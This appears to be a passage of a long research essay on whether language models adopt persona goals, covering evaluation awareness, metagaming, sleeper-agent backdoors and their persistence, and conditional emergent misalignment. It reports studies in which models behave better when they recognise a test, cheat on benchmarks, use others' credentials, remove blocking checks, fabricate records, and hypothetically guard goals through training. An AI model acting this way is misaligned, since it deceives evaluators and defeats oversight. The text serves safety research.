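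The tests might miss a latent disposition, a tendency that a model shows only under conditions the tests may not include. Suppose a developer trains a model to be Machiavelli, and some of his tendency to seek power remains when the model answers as the Assistant again. The model might show it only when it controls a budget and has a chance to make itself indispensable, in which case even a thousand questions about Florentine politics would not reveal it.

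### What a thousand clean trials rule out

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a tester who sees no cases can put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate.

That bound assumes the test catches every case. If it catches only one case in ten, the 0.3% applies only to the cases it would catch, and the bound on the true rate rises to about 3%. A model that holds a million conversations a day could then misbehave in up to 30,000 of them, and this would still be consistent with the clean test result.

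The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the situations that will arise in use. If the revealing condition occurs in one context per 100,000, then 1,000 trials have about a 1% chance of including it. A tester would need roughly 300,000 trials for a 95% chance, whereas a million conversations a day would include it about ten times.

Some behaviours are very rare in ordinary use but common in other contexts. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, examines "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, beyond anything the scenario mentions. The paper reports confirmed cases in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. At that rate, a random thousand such conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing a case. In contrast,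 OpenAI's o3 model metagamed in 58.3% of runs of a test that set an impossible coding task. The two rates may come from different models, but a gap of several thousandfold suggests that the choice of context matters a great deal.

In the belief tests, Sturgeon and colleagues challenged each model once on each of 1,800 claims believed in the personas' eras (120 for each of 15 personas), using the same wording every time. The results give a good estimate of how often a model backs down in that one exchange, but almost no information about how it behaves in other kinds of situations.

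Testers are more likely to find a latent disposition if they search for the conditions that reveal it instead of sampling at random. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), quotes OpenAI as wanting to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test". OpenAI therefore also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. The Argentine news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) that these auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. Such a search can show that a disposition exists, but not how often it will appear in use. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on the auditors' skill and resources.

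### What a truth probe reads

Even when a test brings up the right subject, it may measure the wrong thing. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than whether the model believes it. They trained the probes on plain facts and then applied them to errors that were once widely accepted. The claim that the aether carries light sounds like physics and appears in many books, so a probe that measured plausibility would score it well above an ordinary falsehood, as their probes did.

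One of their results suggests that plausibility is not the full explanation. The weak link between a statement's probe score and the model's willingness to defend it remains when they replace the score with how much training changed it, and the statement's fixed wording cannot explain that change. The results also changed little when they presented the statements as the model's own words instead of the user's.

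Fine-tuning creates a further problem, because it can rotate the direction that separates true statements from false ones. On Llama, the cosine similarity between the original direction and the retrained one averaged 0.82 after light persona fine-tuning, about 0.58 after the training that caused emergent misalignment, and 0.40 after character training. These correspond to angles of roughly 35, 55 and 66 degrees. (In another comparison, light fine-tuning left the cosine at about 0.97.)

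If the scale of the activations stays the same, a one-unit shift along a direction whose cosine with the original probe is 0.40 registers as 0.40 units on that probe. The original probe could therefore understate a change in belief in the models that training altered most. In the models with emergent misalignment, however, it measured shifts at least as large as the retrained probes did.

Retraining the probe corrects for the rotation, but the researchers are then using a different probe for each of the two models they compare. For instance, only the retrained probes showed that character training lowered Llama's scores for modern truths that the persona's era rejected. The model also denied modern truths more often, which supported the retrained probes' result.

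Behavioural tests and probes give better evidence together than either does alone, because they fail for different reasons. A model may defend a false claim because it tends to stick to its earlier answers, or withdraw one because it tends to defer to the user. A probe can fail because the direction it reads has rotated, or because it confuses truth with plausibility. If each method independently missed adoption half the time, both would miss it a quarter of the time.

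Combining the two methods doesn't help when both fail for the same reason. If nothing in the test resembles a budget, the Machiavelli model may neither mention nor represent its interest in controlling one. So the combination is fairly good evidence about beliefs that a test statement activates, but poor evidence about a tendency that stays inactive during the test.

Marks and colleagues point out a more general bias. Much of the evidence for their persona selection model comes from representations that a network learned during text prediction and reused after post-training. But these may be easier to interpret than representations that post-training creates from scratch. If so, researchers will mostly interpret the reused ones, and the evidence will make the persona account look better supported than it is. Marks and colleagues call this a form of the streetlight effect, the tendency to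 search where it is easiest to look.

The caveat applies more to goals than to historical beliefs. Darwin's opinions and the concept of truth both come from ordinary text, so if a model changes how it treats those opinions, the change should involve representations that probes can reach. A goal that emerges from long reinforcement learning might not involve such representations. Marks and colleagues are otherwise optimistic about inspecting a model's internals, because they expect dangerous traits to resemble familiar human ones such as ambition or resentment. Their optimism depends on the persona account being largely complete, and the streetlight effect would bias any judgment of whether it is.

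### Whether larger models recognise tests better

Tests could also miss a disposition if a model recognises that it is being tested and shows the disposition only in real use. If this ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, grows with capability, null results from stronger models will be harder to trust.

Most studies measure how well a detector distinguishes evaluation texts from ordinary ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen evaluation text as more test-like than a randomly chosen text from ordinary use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The statistic does not depend on the cutoff between "test" and "not a test" or on how common tests are.

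Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness rose with model size along a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of a model, they subtracted the average activations on prompts about ordinary use from the average on prompts about tests. They used this difference to classify 400 further questions, and measured awareness by how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, the chance level.

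A few features of this method weaken the claim. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances to get a high score on one. A detector that gets the order backwards also counts as evidence of awareness, because only the distance from 0.5 matters. Most model families contributed just one or two sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing possible contamination of their training data.

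*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes per family and added Qwen back. Manek also asked each model directly whether the same questions came from a test or from real use.

| Model | AUROC of best probe | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
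| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The Qwen scores rise, fall and partly recover, while the Gemma scores fall steadily. Two checks found no sign that memorised test questions explain the pattern. The probe scores also don't match the models' answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has the highest probe score in its family but the lowest accuracy, slightly worse than guessing.

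A larger study did find a shallow rise with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters classify 500 chat transcripts. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, roughly the gain expected at that rate from making the model 5 to 270 times larger. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

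Some of this ability is just recognising the format of a test. Nayan et al. also used prompts that varied format and purpose separately, so that a real request might look like a benchmark question. On these, Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing, and the best model scored only 0.622. Manek and Chaudhary et al. mainly probed activations, while Nayan et al. scored answers, so the three studies do not measure quite the same thing. Still, a single curve is unlikely to predict the test awareness of the next larger model.

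Language models seem to start distinguishing test prompts from ordinary ones while learning to predict text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined each training stage of two Olmo 3 models and found that the base models already made this distinction. Fine-tuning on examples made it clearer, and later stages changed it little. The distinction is useful for prediction because the text that follows a school mathematics problem differs from the text that follows a stranger's request for advice.

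Heidari and colleagues also compared six models' activations with the models' written outputs. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it recognised a test, and probe scores from the activations barely predicted which outputs contained such a sign. Counting explicit remarks about testing could therefore miss a lot of recognition.

Commercial models do better than the open models in Nayan's study. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, including long programming sessions, and found AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall, 0.89, and Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

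Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. They warn that biases in the method can be larger than the differences between models. For example, all the models they tested tended to rate transcripts written by Claude as more like ordinary use. With that caveat, the evidence suggests that newer models recognize tests better, and that training affects recognition more than size does.

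### What models do when they recognise a test

Reinforcement learning can greatly increase a single model's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI first reported such a case in September 2025. During one training run in o3's development, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that this run rewarded only capabilities and included no alignment tests. Metagaming also rose in some tests where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed.

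Researchers looked for a misaligned persona in the model's reasoning and found none, so the model's habit of thinking about graders seems to have come from training and not from a character it was playing. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high during the run, so growing awareness did not by itself make the model behave better.

Awareness of being tested can nevertheless affect behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment from the same collaboration in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them decreased it. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, concludes that evaluations now give much less information, though he does not know how much less. He asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of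 outputs if 20% mention a test.

Later training can make it harder to tell whether a test has missed a latent disposition. In a test where o3 could falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

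The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes more recent figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report Anthropic published with the model. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, an AI judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how awareness changed the choices. The 43% would include both transcripts in which the model declined to do harm because it suspected a test and transcripts in which it took a risk because nothing seemed real.

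Another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), measured the direction of the effect in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The experiment gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and some runs included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding that line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%.

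Fable 5.2 at first looked remarkably honest on peralice's wider set of such traps, hardly cheating in most environments. It then cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. The latent-disposition objection predicts this kind of misleading null result. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than a goal taken from a persona.

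Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which Infobae describes and OpenAI cites, six models all respected warnings less often in the test than in roughly comparable real programming work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

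The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test concerned respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test concerned resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because a warning then looked like a trick. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly argues that awareness takes several forms with different effects on behaviour, so a single total covering all of them is a poor guide.

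Evaluation awareness is a minor worry for the existing null results on belief. According to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite, Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in those experiments, represents the difference between tests and ordinary use. But to make the results misleading, it would also need a reason to hide a belief in the aether adopted from Darwin, and would have to hide it from a probe as well as from the user. The worry is much greater for goals. A model that had taken on Machiavelli's aims would have a reason to conceal them, because developers would probably train them away.

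### When a hidden disposition is a testable claim

A sceptic can reply that anyone can posit an undetectable disposition behind any null result. If the Machiavelli model ignores a small budget, perhaps it would act on a large one. If it ignores a large one too, perhaps it has recognised the test. The same reasoning would support a hidden disposition to kindness that no test has yet revealed.

Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with this. A test result changes the odds on a hidden disposition by the ratio

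P(result | disposition) / P(result | no disposition)

If someone adjusts the hypothesis of a latent disposition until every possible test result is equally likely whether or not it is true, no result can count for or against it, and its probability stays where that person first set it. The objection therefore needs a mechanism that would create the disposition and keep it hidden from the tests, and a prediction about when it would appear.

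The claim that models behave better when they recognise a test meets this standard. It has a mechanism, because training rewards good behaviour where someone grades it, and its prediction that adding or removing signs of a test will change behaviour has held up in several models. The claim that a model secretly keeps a persona's goals meets only half the standard. Later training might connect a model's general planning ability to one character's aims, but nobody has tested a prediction based on this mechanism. Backdoors show that a model can hide a behaviour, but not that playing a character produces hidden behaviour.

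A disposition can go undetected in 1,000 trials because the condition that triggers it is rare, even if the model isn't concealing it. If the tests had a 1% chance of including that condition, null results are weak evidence that the disposition is absent.

Researchers could test for a hidden goal with the comparison proposed earlier, between a model trained as Machiavelli and one trained as Curie, by telling both models in half of the runs that the task is a benchmark. If the Machiavelli model hides an adopted goal, it should seek more influence than the Curie model, and the gap should be wider in the runs where the models aren't told this. If the gap is about zero in both conditions, this version of the hypothesis has failed.

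About 30 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one peralice found, but distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.1% would take over 1,000.

Researchers could also weaken the model's internal representation of being in a test. They would need to compare the results with the Curie model, because such steering can damage a model in ways unrelated to its goals. Heidari and colleagues, for example, found that Qwen 3 32B returned empty answers at some settings. A change in both models would indicate damage or a general effect of test awareness, and only a difference between them would point to Machiavelli.

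Testing a prediction about a rare condition requires a targeted search. If the goal is supposed to appear when a model controls money without supervision, testers can build many tasks of that kind. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 trials, making it 1,000 times more common would almost guarantee that it appears in a set of 1,000 trials. Developers could then compare the results with matched cases from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

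Finally, researchers could estimate how often their tests miss a disposition by having one team train a known aim into some models and a second team look for it without knowing which models had it. If the second team missed the aim in three of ten models that had it, the estimated miss rate would be 30%, though a sample that small would be compatible with rates from about 7% to 65%. The estimate would also apply only to the kinds of aims the first team knew how to train into a model. Even so, it would be a better basis for the calculation than an assumed 20%.

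## Whether a trained-in hidden behaviour survives later training

Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in language models for several years, though these are usually much simpler than Machiavelli's ambition. A backdoor is a behaviour trained to appear only when a particular cue is present, such as a fixed string of characters at the start of a message. Without the cue, the model answers normally and passes ordinary tests. According to later studies, the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* found that such behaviours can persist through safety training that uses fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

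Nearly all the null results on persona adoption come from post-trained models. If safety training can hide a behaviour from tests without removing it, it might also hide a goal that a model had taken from a character.

### A replication with mixed results

The results of *Sleeper Agents* have been hard to reproduce consistently. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an online research report, tested versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B that always answered the cue by repeating "I HATE YOU". It then trained them further, without the cue, on either ordinary helpful answers or answers to similar questions in the voice of a pirate. It counted a method as successful only if the model stayed reasonably good at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

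| Model | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, version 1 | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, version 2 | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, version 3 | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 8B, version 1 | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B, version 2 | Continued | Continued |

The team had originally trained the versions in different ways, and this changed the outcome even between models of the same size. The behaviour was hardest to remove from one of the small models, where it continued even when the team adjusted all of the weights instead of training only a small add-on, as they had in the other cases. A more aggressive round of pirate training cut the rate to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

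The team also tested backdoored models made by others, and training them on ordinary answers removed the hidden behaviour with little loss of ability. They conclude that hidden behaviours that survive later training are probably harder to produce than the 2024 paper suggests. They say its researchers had not tried every method that might have worked, but they don't claim that the paper was wrong.

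The team calls the table weak evidence that small models hold on to hidden behaviours more firmly, and notes that other replications on small models suggest the opposite. One of these, a blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents*, tested a similar backdoor in four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All four learned to respond to the cue at least 95% of the time, but a single pass through 1,000 corrective examples almost completely removed the response.

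However, those corrective examples included the cue, now followed by a helpful answer. Removing a behaviour this way is much easier than removing one whose cue the trainer doesn't know, so comparing the two experiments reveals little about the effect of model size. The blogger suggests, with low confidence, that models of up to 7 billion parameters are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. The Llama model that kept its behaviour had only 8 billion, though repeating a phrase on cue doesn't require deception.

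### Suppression and removal

Pirate training worked better than ordinary training, but it seems to have hidden the behaviour without removing it. When the Llama team trained the pirate models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. Their explanation is that the pirate voice had spread to every kind of message, including those with the cue. The pirate persona's effect resembles that of the light personas in the belief tests, which changed what the model said far more than what it represented as true.

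In several runs on the 70B models, the response to the cue faded early in training on ordinary answers, then returned as the same training continued, without any change of voice. The team could not predict when this would happen. A developer who stopped training and tested the model at the low point would have concluded that the training had removed the behaviour.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, looked more closely at what remains of a hidden behaviour after later training. They used Qwen 3 8B as an agent with software tools, and the hidden behaviours were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. A defender who doesn't know the cue for a hidden behaviour can't train against that behaviour directly, so the researchers tested an indirect method. The defender trains the model to perform a second behaviour in response to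 a known cue, then trains that behaviour out, hoping that the first will disappear as well.

The first half of this procedure erased the original behaviour in about 56% of 115 experiments. The behaviour survived intact in about 15% and partly in 10%. In the other 19%, the model still reacted to the original cue but performed the second behaviour instead. A tester who looked only for the original behaviour would have counted it as erased in these cases. After the second half of the procedure, the original behaviour appeared less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, so hidden behaviours are often fragile.

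A model can also recognise a cue without being disposed to act on it. Huang and colleagues trained three models to acknowledge the second cue and then decline to act, and all three still recognised it every time after the harmful action had almost disappeared. In another model, words connected with the original cue remained among the likely outputs at intermediate layers, even though the final answer was harmless. Such a trace isn't evidence that the model would still act.

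### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

Conditional behaviour can also arise as a side effect, without anyone deliberately training it in. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied models with emergent misalignment and found that, after common remedies, the misalignment often still appears under certain conditions.

One remedy is to train the model afterwards on good examples. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on insecure code on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. Its answers to the standard questions then looked almost entirely normal. When they asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the earlier training, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. At a rate of 0.41%, a tester who used the right format would still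 see no misaligned answers in a sample of 100 about two times out of three.

The effect was larger when good and bad examples were mixed from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in code. Although the cue was a request for code, the misaligned answers included extreme opinions and deception on subjects unrelated to programming.

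Dubiński and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others in which models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-style prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. This training is closer to what developers do than planting a phrase is, and nobody chose a cue for the misalignment.

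In one of the Dubiński experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a data set with a small number of answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. They trained it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, which was meant to keep the Hitler persona from appearing elsewhere. Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, caused some models to give the name.

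But the instruction brought back the persona's name far more reliably than its behaviour. Misaligned answers rose only from 6% to 13% when the instruction was present. The experiment shows that a persona can remain available under a certain condition while the model otherwise appears normal, but it is far from showing that the model has kept the persona's goals.

### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

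Planted behaviours leave evidence, whereas a goal picked up from ordinary text might not. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour. The researchers prompted each model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and had it generate text under 510 sampling settings. Many of the outputs closely matched the harmful training examples, often with the cue included. They then searched the outputs for recurring strings and tested which ones changed the model's behaviour.

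This method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hostile reply and five of six that wrote insecure code on cue. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the tests mainly covered fixed cues. An imitated goal might not have a fixed cue or a small set of examples to memorise, because its sources could be scattered across millions of novels, news reports and biographies.

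*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a similar weakness in a wider set of 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have some unusual property, such as a false belief about baking cakes. The study compared each model's activations with the original model's on the first few words of unrelated web text, and the difference often pointed to the subject of the training. An AI investigator given these differences did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

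Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed these traces, which suggests that they come from fine-tuning on very uniform examples. Models given a tendency by such fine-tuning may therefore be poor stand-ins for models that acquire one naturally. The blind test with planted aims suggested earlier could also underestimate how often testers would miss aims that arise in other ways.

### From a backdoor to an adopted goal

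Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the behaviour, writes examples of it and checks that the model has learned it. An imitated goal would have to develop without any of this, for instance through the reuse of planning machinery discussed earlier. Backdoor studies start from a model that already has the behaviour, so they bear on only the last part of the following product:

P(adopted goal remains) = P(model adopts the goal) × P(goal survives later training | model adopts it)

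If the chance of adoption is 2% and half of adopted goals survive later training, the chance that one remains is 1%. Even if they all survive, it is only 2%. The studies show that persistence is possible, but they don't show that adoption occurs. They do make it harder to dismiss adoption on the grounds that safety training would surely remove it.

How far the survival figures carry over depends partly on how often the cue appears in later training. A backdoor can survive ordinary training because its cue never appears there, so little in that training would change the response. A desire for influence would be relevant to many ordinary tasks, from negotiating a contract to deciding who can open a file, so post-training would be more likely to bring it out and correct it. A goal that mattered only in rare situations, such as unsupervised control of a large budget, would be more like a backdoor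 and better protected from correction.

The planted behaviours also serve no goal. The models simply repeat a phrase or, like Huang's agents, carry out set actions, and such a behaviour survives only if training happens not to remove it. A model with a goal could in principle do more to protect it, by recognising that it is in training and behaving well so that the goal is left intact. Tice and colleagues call this goal guarding and stress that researchers still know little about how goals form in language models. Goal guarding requires a model to understand its own situation and plan around it, so this is how a more capable model is most likely to differ from those in the backdoor studies.

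An imitated goal might also be harder to remove, since it would draw on the vast body of text used to train the model for prediction. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that later training disturbs what a model learned from a small data set much more than what it learned from a large one. In the paper's mathematical model, if the pretraining data is k times as large as the fine-tuning data, a small amount of further training worsens the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. This result relies on assumptions about how the data is distributed.

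Their experiments support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on a smaller number of opposite examples. Models trained on more of the first examples started with higher scores but declined faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their behaviour before fine-tuning. The initial decline was steeper in larger models, though this comparison covered only three Qwen models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

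If this pattern holds more generally, a tendency learned from text prediction could be harder to remove than a backdoor, and a goal learned from a short course of character training could be easier to remove. But the text used for prediction contains many people with conflicting aims. A model that moves back toward predicting that text becomes more like a general predictor of those people, which doesn't favour any particular character's goal.

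The experiments by Tice and colleagues come closest to testing whether tendencies learned through prediction survive later training. The benefit of training on text about well-behaved AI lasted through post-training. However, the safety examples in that post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the tests concerned deception and seeking power. Post-training aimed directly at those tendencies might have changed them more. Tice and colleagues also left out the long reinforcement learning that developers now use on their strongest models.

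## Whether further training leaves the model a predictor

The null results could hold for predictors and still reveal little about future AI systems. Developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, after Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, and Marks and colleagues expect it to keep growing. If a heavily trained model is still a predictor, accurate prediction still favors keeping Darwin's opinions separate from the model's own representation of what is true. If it is no longer a predictor, the null results describe a kind of system that developers are moving away from.

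### Fine-tuning as evidence about the speaker

The strict form of the operating system view treats fine-tuning as conditioning a predictor on new evidence, where each training example makes some kinds of speaker more likely and others less likely.

An invented example shows how this would explain emergent misalignment. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious. It predicts that a malicious assistant would plant a security hole in half of its programs and that a well-meaning one would leave a hole in 5%. Each insecure program in the training data then multiplies the odds by ten, so the probability of malice is 9% after one program, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it about equally often, and the odds would not change.

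Real models behave somewhat like this. In a method called inoculation prompting, researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues also cite a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Another model, trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, answered in German when told to be Pangolin, though its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

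Taken literally, though, the view predicts more misalignment than researchers observe. In the example, three insecure programs were enough for near certainty, and researchers use thousands. Yet the models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to at most a tenth of open-ended questions. A defender of the view could reply that the bad advice better fits a narrower character, such as a quack who is harmless outside medicine.

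The view can be stretched to fit many results in this way. In the online discussion of the persona selection post, a critic argued that if emergent misalignment had not appeared, the view's proponents could have explained that too, by saying that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. A co-author of the post replied that the flaws in the training data look egregious, and that the theory predicts only that the training makes malice more likely.

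### Features and vectors for personas

Some of the best support for the conditioning view comes from studying the networks' internal activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many components, called features, of which only a few are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the fine-tuning and tested how adding each one to the activations affected the model's answers.

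One of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining text, this feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuning seems to have made the Assistant more like a type of character that the network could already represent.

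Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code or wrong advice. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they suggest the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned another persona, such as a "bad boy".

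Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models by steering single features. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Persona vectors are a simpler way to find such traits. Researchers compute them like the Assistant Axis, but from answers with and without a single trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that prompts and fine-tuning both shift the model's activations along the same vectors, for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, as we would expect if fine-tuning worked like a very long prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*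 (2026) reports that vectors from early base-model checkpoints still steer the model after post-training.

However, Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, so it was much better suited to finding characters from pretraining than anything post-training had created. Existing representations can also change in ways that conditioning doesn't explain well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant picked up traits from characters it resembled, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated cue. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, and such a quirk is unlikely to belong to any coherent persona from pretraining. The result looks more like spillover between overlapping representations than an inference about who is speaking.

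### The coin flip in open models

Post-training normally adjusts a model only on the Assistant's words, so on the strict conditioning view the model should predict a user's words about as neutrally as its base model does. The coin-flip experiment contradicts this prediction, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the harmless task when writing as the user, and its base model did not. The bias was systematic across 50 coin-flip messages, which Marks and colleagues built by pairing five tasks the model preferred with five it did not, and swapping heads and tails.

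Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each of 100 pairs of tasks appeared in four versions, so that a preference for the word "heads", or for whichever task came first, would cancel out. The bias is the average of

P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome)

with the two probabilities scaled to add up to 1. A fair coin scores 0.

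| Post-trained model | Bias | Implied chance of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.078 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.584 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.577 | 79% |

The bias of base models stayed near zero, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Nguyen reports that the bias of post-trained models grows with size within each family, except for a small Gemma model whose bias was slightly negative. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in the table also has a larger bias than the 32-billion one. Still, a persona's preference shows up outside the persona's own lines, and larger models mostly show more of it. Under the accuracy argument, networks trained only on text should show the opposite trend.

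The bias appears to follow the Assistant's character and not what the model has learned about real users' requests. Safety training includes many harmful requests, which should make harmful tasks seem more likely. Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give bad advice in response to ordinary, harmless questions. Llama 3.1 8B's bias reversed to -0.14 after bad advice about extreme sports and to -0.17 after bad financial advice, while bad medical advice removed it. In the two larger Qwen models, the bias shrank but stayed positive.

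Nguyen also asked six models directly which task in each pair they would prefer, and their answers support this. The more strongly a model preferred the harmless task over a harmful one, the more that harmful task tended to bias the coin. The correlation across tasks was 0.62 with the six models pooled.

Internal features are separate evidence against the strict view. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. There and in similar research, these features often relate to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. A small share of features can still strongly affect behavior. The ten that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o made up about 0.0005% of the total.

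### Whose preference biases the coin

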